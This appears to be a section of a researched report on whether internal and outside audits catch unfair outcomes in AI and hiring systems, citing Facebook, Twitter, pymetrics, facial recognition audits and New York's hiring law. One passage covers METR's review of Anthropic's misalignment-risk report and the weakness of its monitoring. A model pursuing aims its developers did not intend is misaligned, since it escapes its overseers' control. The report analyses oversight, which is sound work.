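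Another weakness was that several evaluations depended on AI models from other companies. Anthropic used a dataset with toxicity labels from OpenAI's software, and Meta used test sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-3. Shieh and Monroe-White warn that this hides biases in the measuring tools. They cite evidence that toxicity detectors wrongly flag posts in which people describe experiencing racism, so a company that tuned its model to lower a toxicity score could silence the people it meant to protect.

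OpenAI's study of names is the best evidence for the argument, though the review does not include it. Among ordinary requests, OpenAI found that stereotypes were most common in story-writing, as the critics would predict. But the study is also evidence against the broader claim, because the company's own staff designed and ran it.

The figure of 17 out of 23 has other limits. "To some extent" covers a wide range, from attempts to extract slurs to mild questions about stereotypes. The review covers what companies published when they released models, and they may have run other tests. Some of the missed harms it lists come from different kinds of system, including welfare and policing software described in a 2018 book. Most importantly, the researchers did not count how many harms each type of test finds in the same model. The review gives good reason to think these reports could not have ruled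 out bias in everyday use, but it doesn't show how common that bias was or that companies' unpublished audits also missed it.

A company could check whether its usual audits miss unfair outcomes by running two kinds of test on the same model. One team would run a standard set of bias benchmarks. Another would take a random sample of ordinary requests and vary the names and other group markers. If the second team found differences in how the model treats groups that the first had missed, and a further sample confirmed them, the company would know what its usual tests leave out.

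### How outside checks compare

In a 2020 report that Facebook published, the company's civil rights auditors found that it had fairness tools but did not require anyone to use them. One of these tools, Fairness Flow, looked for gaps in training data and differences in a model's accuracy between groups. Some teams did not have access to it, and staff had applied it only a limited number of times. Product teams could also consult fairness experts, but this was voluntary too, and only teams that had already noticed a possible problem would do so.

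Internal checks at Facebook sometimes worked. While developing Portal, a video-calling device, staff noticed that its camera followed people of some genders and skin tones less well than others. They built test data with a wider range of people and used it to improve the camera. The report gives no error rates from before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The auditors said they could not judge whether the newer programmes worked, partly because they lacked full access to them. They argued that fairness checks should be mandatory for every team that builds models. WHYY's *Facebook civil rights audit* notes that the recommendations were not binding on Facebook.

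Outside pressure on Facebook over its advertising system had legal force behind it. In December 2019, researchers from Northeastern University and the nonprofit Upturn reported that one of the company's tools for choosing who saw an advert could still produce biased audiences after the company had removed information such as sex and age. The US housing department had already charged Facebook with discrimination in how it delivered housing adverts. The company eventually accepted the settlement over those adverts, which set monitored targets that went much further than the voluntary programmes.

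Outside auditors can also choose too narrow a test. The academics whom pymetrics paid confirmed that its software carried out the company's fairness check as described. But the check took place before employers used each model, so it could not reveal the adverse impact that later appeared in real applications. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, describes a similar mistake by the US government agency that regularly tests facial recognition systems, which failed for years to compare demographic groups. When it did, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

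The agency changed its tests after academics published an audit of commercial software that guessed people's gender from their faces. That audit also led to the closest thing to a comparison of audited and unaudited products. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies named in the audit. The companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points in a little over a year. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Nobody chose the companies at random, and Amazon and Kairos have no first-round results to compare, so the audit can't be credited with the whole difference. But such large, fast improvements suggest the named companies could have fixed the problem earlier if they had looked for it or cared enough about it.

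#### New York's hiring law

Few employers have published the bias audits that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, gives a citywide total of around 20 and judges that the law failed to make hiring fairer.

Employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. After lobbying by large employers and software vendors, the city narrowed the rules to tools that replace human judgement or largely determine a decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and one with a poor audit result has a reason to decide that they don't. The published audits may therefore come mainly from employers with good results. Auditors also told Groves and her colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed.

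The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that fails. It relies on publicity, and the city relied on complaints to enforce it but received very few. When the state comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed, they found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one. These involved missing audits and notices rather than biased tools, but the difference shows how much an enforcer can miss by waiting for complaints.

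Groves finds that the law had some benefits. It established a standard test, and auditors said it had led some companies to adopt wider responsible AI practices. A better law would probably make the software vendor responsible for the audit, require separate results for each job and specify what must happen after a failure.

#### Reviewing a company's own conclusion

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an outsider can test a company's reasoning, though they concern catastrophic risk rather than fairness. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of that July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling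 out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A fairness auditor should likewise separate whether a company's claim is true from whether its test could have shown the claim to be false. A company may be right that its hiring tool treats groups equally, even if its test was too weak to detect unequal treatment. Twitter's 200 trials were a weak test of this kind. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

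### Why audits miss problems, and why companies leave them unfixed

An audit can fail because nobody finds the problem or because nobody fixes it. The table shows separately whether problems were found and whether they were fixed in the systems that companies or the city of Amsterdam checked themselves.

| System | Did staff find the problem before the public did? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
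| Twitter's photo cropping | No, the first test passed it | Twitter stopped cropping most photos |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Yes | Amazon abandoned it, partly because it worked badly |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Yes | The city abandoned it, partly because it worked badly |
| Twitter's timeline | Yes | Twitter published the result but announced no fix |
| ChatGPT's use of names | Yes, though the measured effect was small | OpenAI added the test to its standard set |
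| Gemini's pictures of people | Unknown | Google withdrew the feature for about six months |
| Instagram's account rules | Yes | Employees say a revised version launched without a new test |

Poor access does little to explain the missed problems in this table. Twitter's staff had the cropping algorithm both times, and Google's staff could send Gemini as many requests as they liked. Access is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders, as the civil rights auditors found at Facebook. Inside companies, the main access problem is missing data on which group each person belongs to. This limited the Instagram researchers and gave managers grounds to dispute their result.

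The choice of test explains more about why audits miss unfair outcomes. Twitter's first sample was too small, and the auditors of pymetrics tested its safeguard instead of its effect on real applicants. Google corrected for one bias but missed the opposite one. Avoiding these faults required no special access or expertise. An independent reviewer could have spotted each one in a written test plan by asking how large a gap the test could detect, and for whom.

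Whether a company fixes a problem seems to depend less on whether an audit finds it than on who has authority and what the company would lose by fixing it. The Instagram researchers had a clear result before launch but no power to delay the new rules. Where organisations did act, usually they had little to lose from the change, the system was already failing, or the public was watching. Twitter lost little when it stopped cropping photos, because users prefer to see the whole photo, but changing how the timeline ranked posts could have affected how long people stayed on the site. This pattern rests on a few cases, and none of the companies has explained its decisions in enough detail to confirm it.

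Kun distinguishes between judging a system, imposing a sanction and updating the system, and argues that accountability requires a sanction. The facial analysis audit is a partial counterexample, since it had no legal force and the companies still improved their products. Bad publicity may have served as the sanction. An internal audit that stays secret can't create that pressure, so someone inside the company must be able to refuse a launch.

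Companies' incentives to publish affect what anyone can know about whether internal audits catch unfair outcomes. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* contrasts Twitter, which released its unflattering study of political amplification, with Facebook, whose internal findings reached the public through a whistleblower. Publishing the study led to headlines saying that Twitter had admitted to favouring the right, which a company that had never done the study would have avoided.

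Companies could reduce this penalty by agreeing to publish on the same terms. Each company would register an audit before starting it, stating what it would measure and what result would count as a failure, and later report whether the product passed and what changed. The details could stay confidential. Even a count of audits started, problems found and problems fixed would let outsiders see how many results a company had kept to itself.
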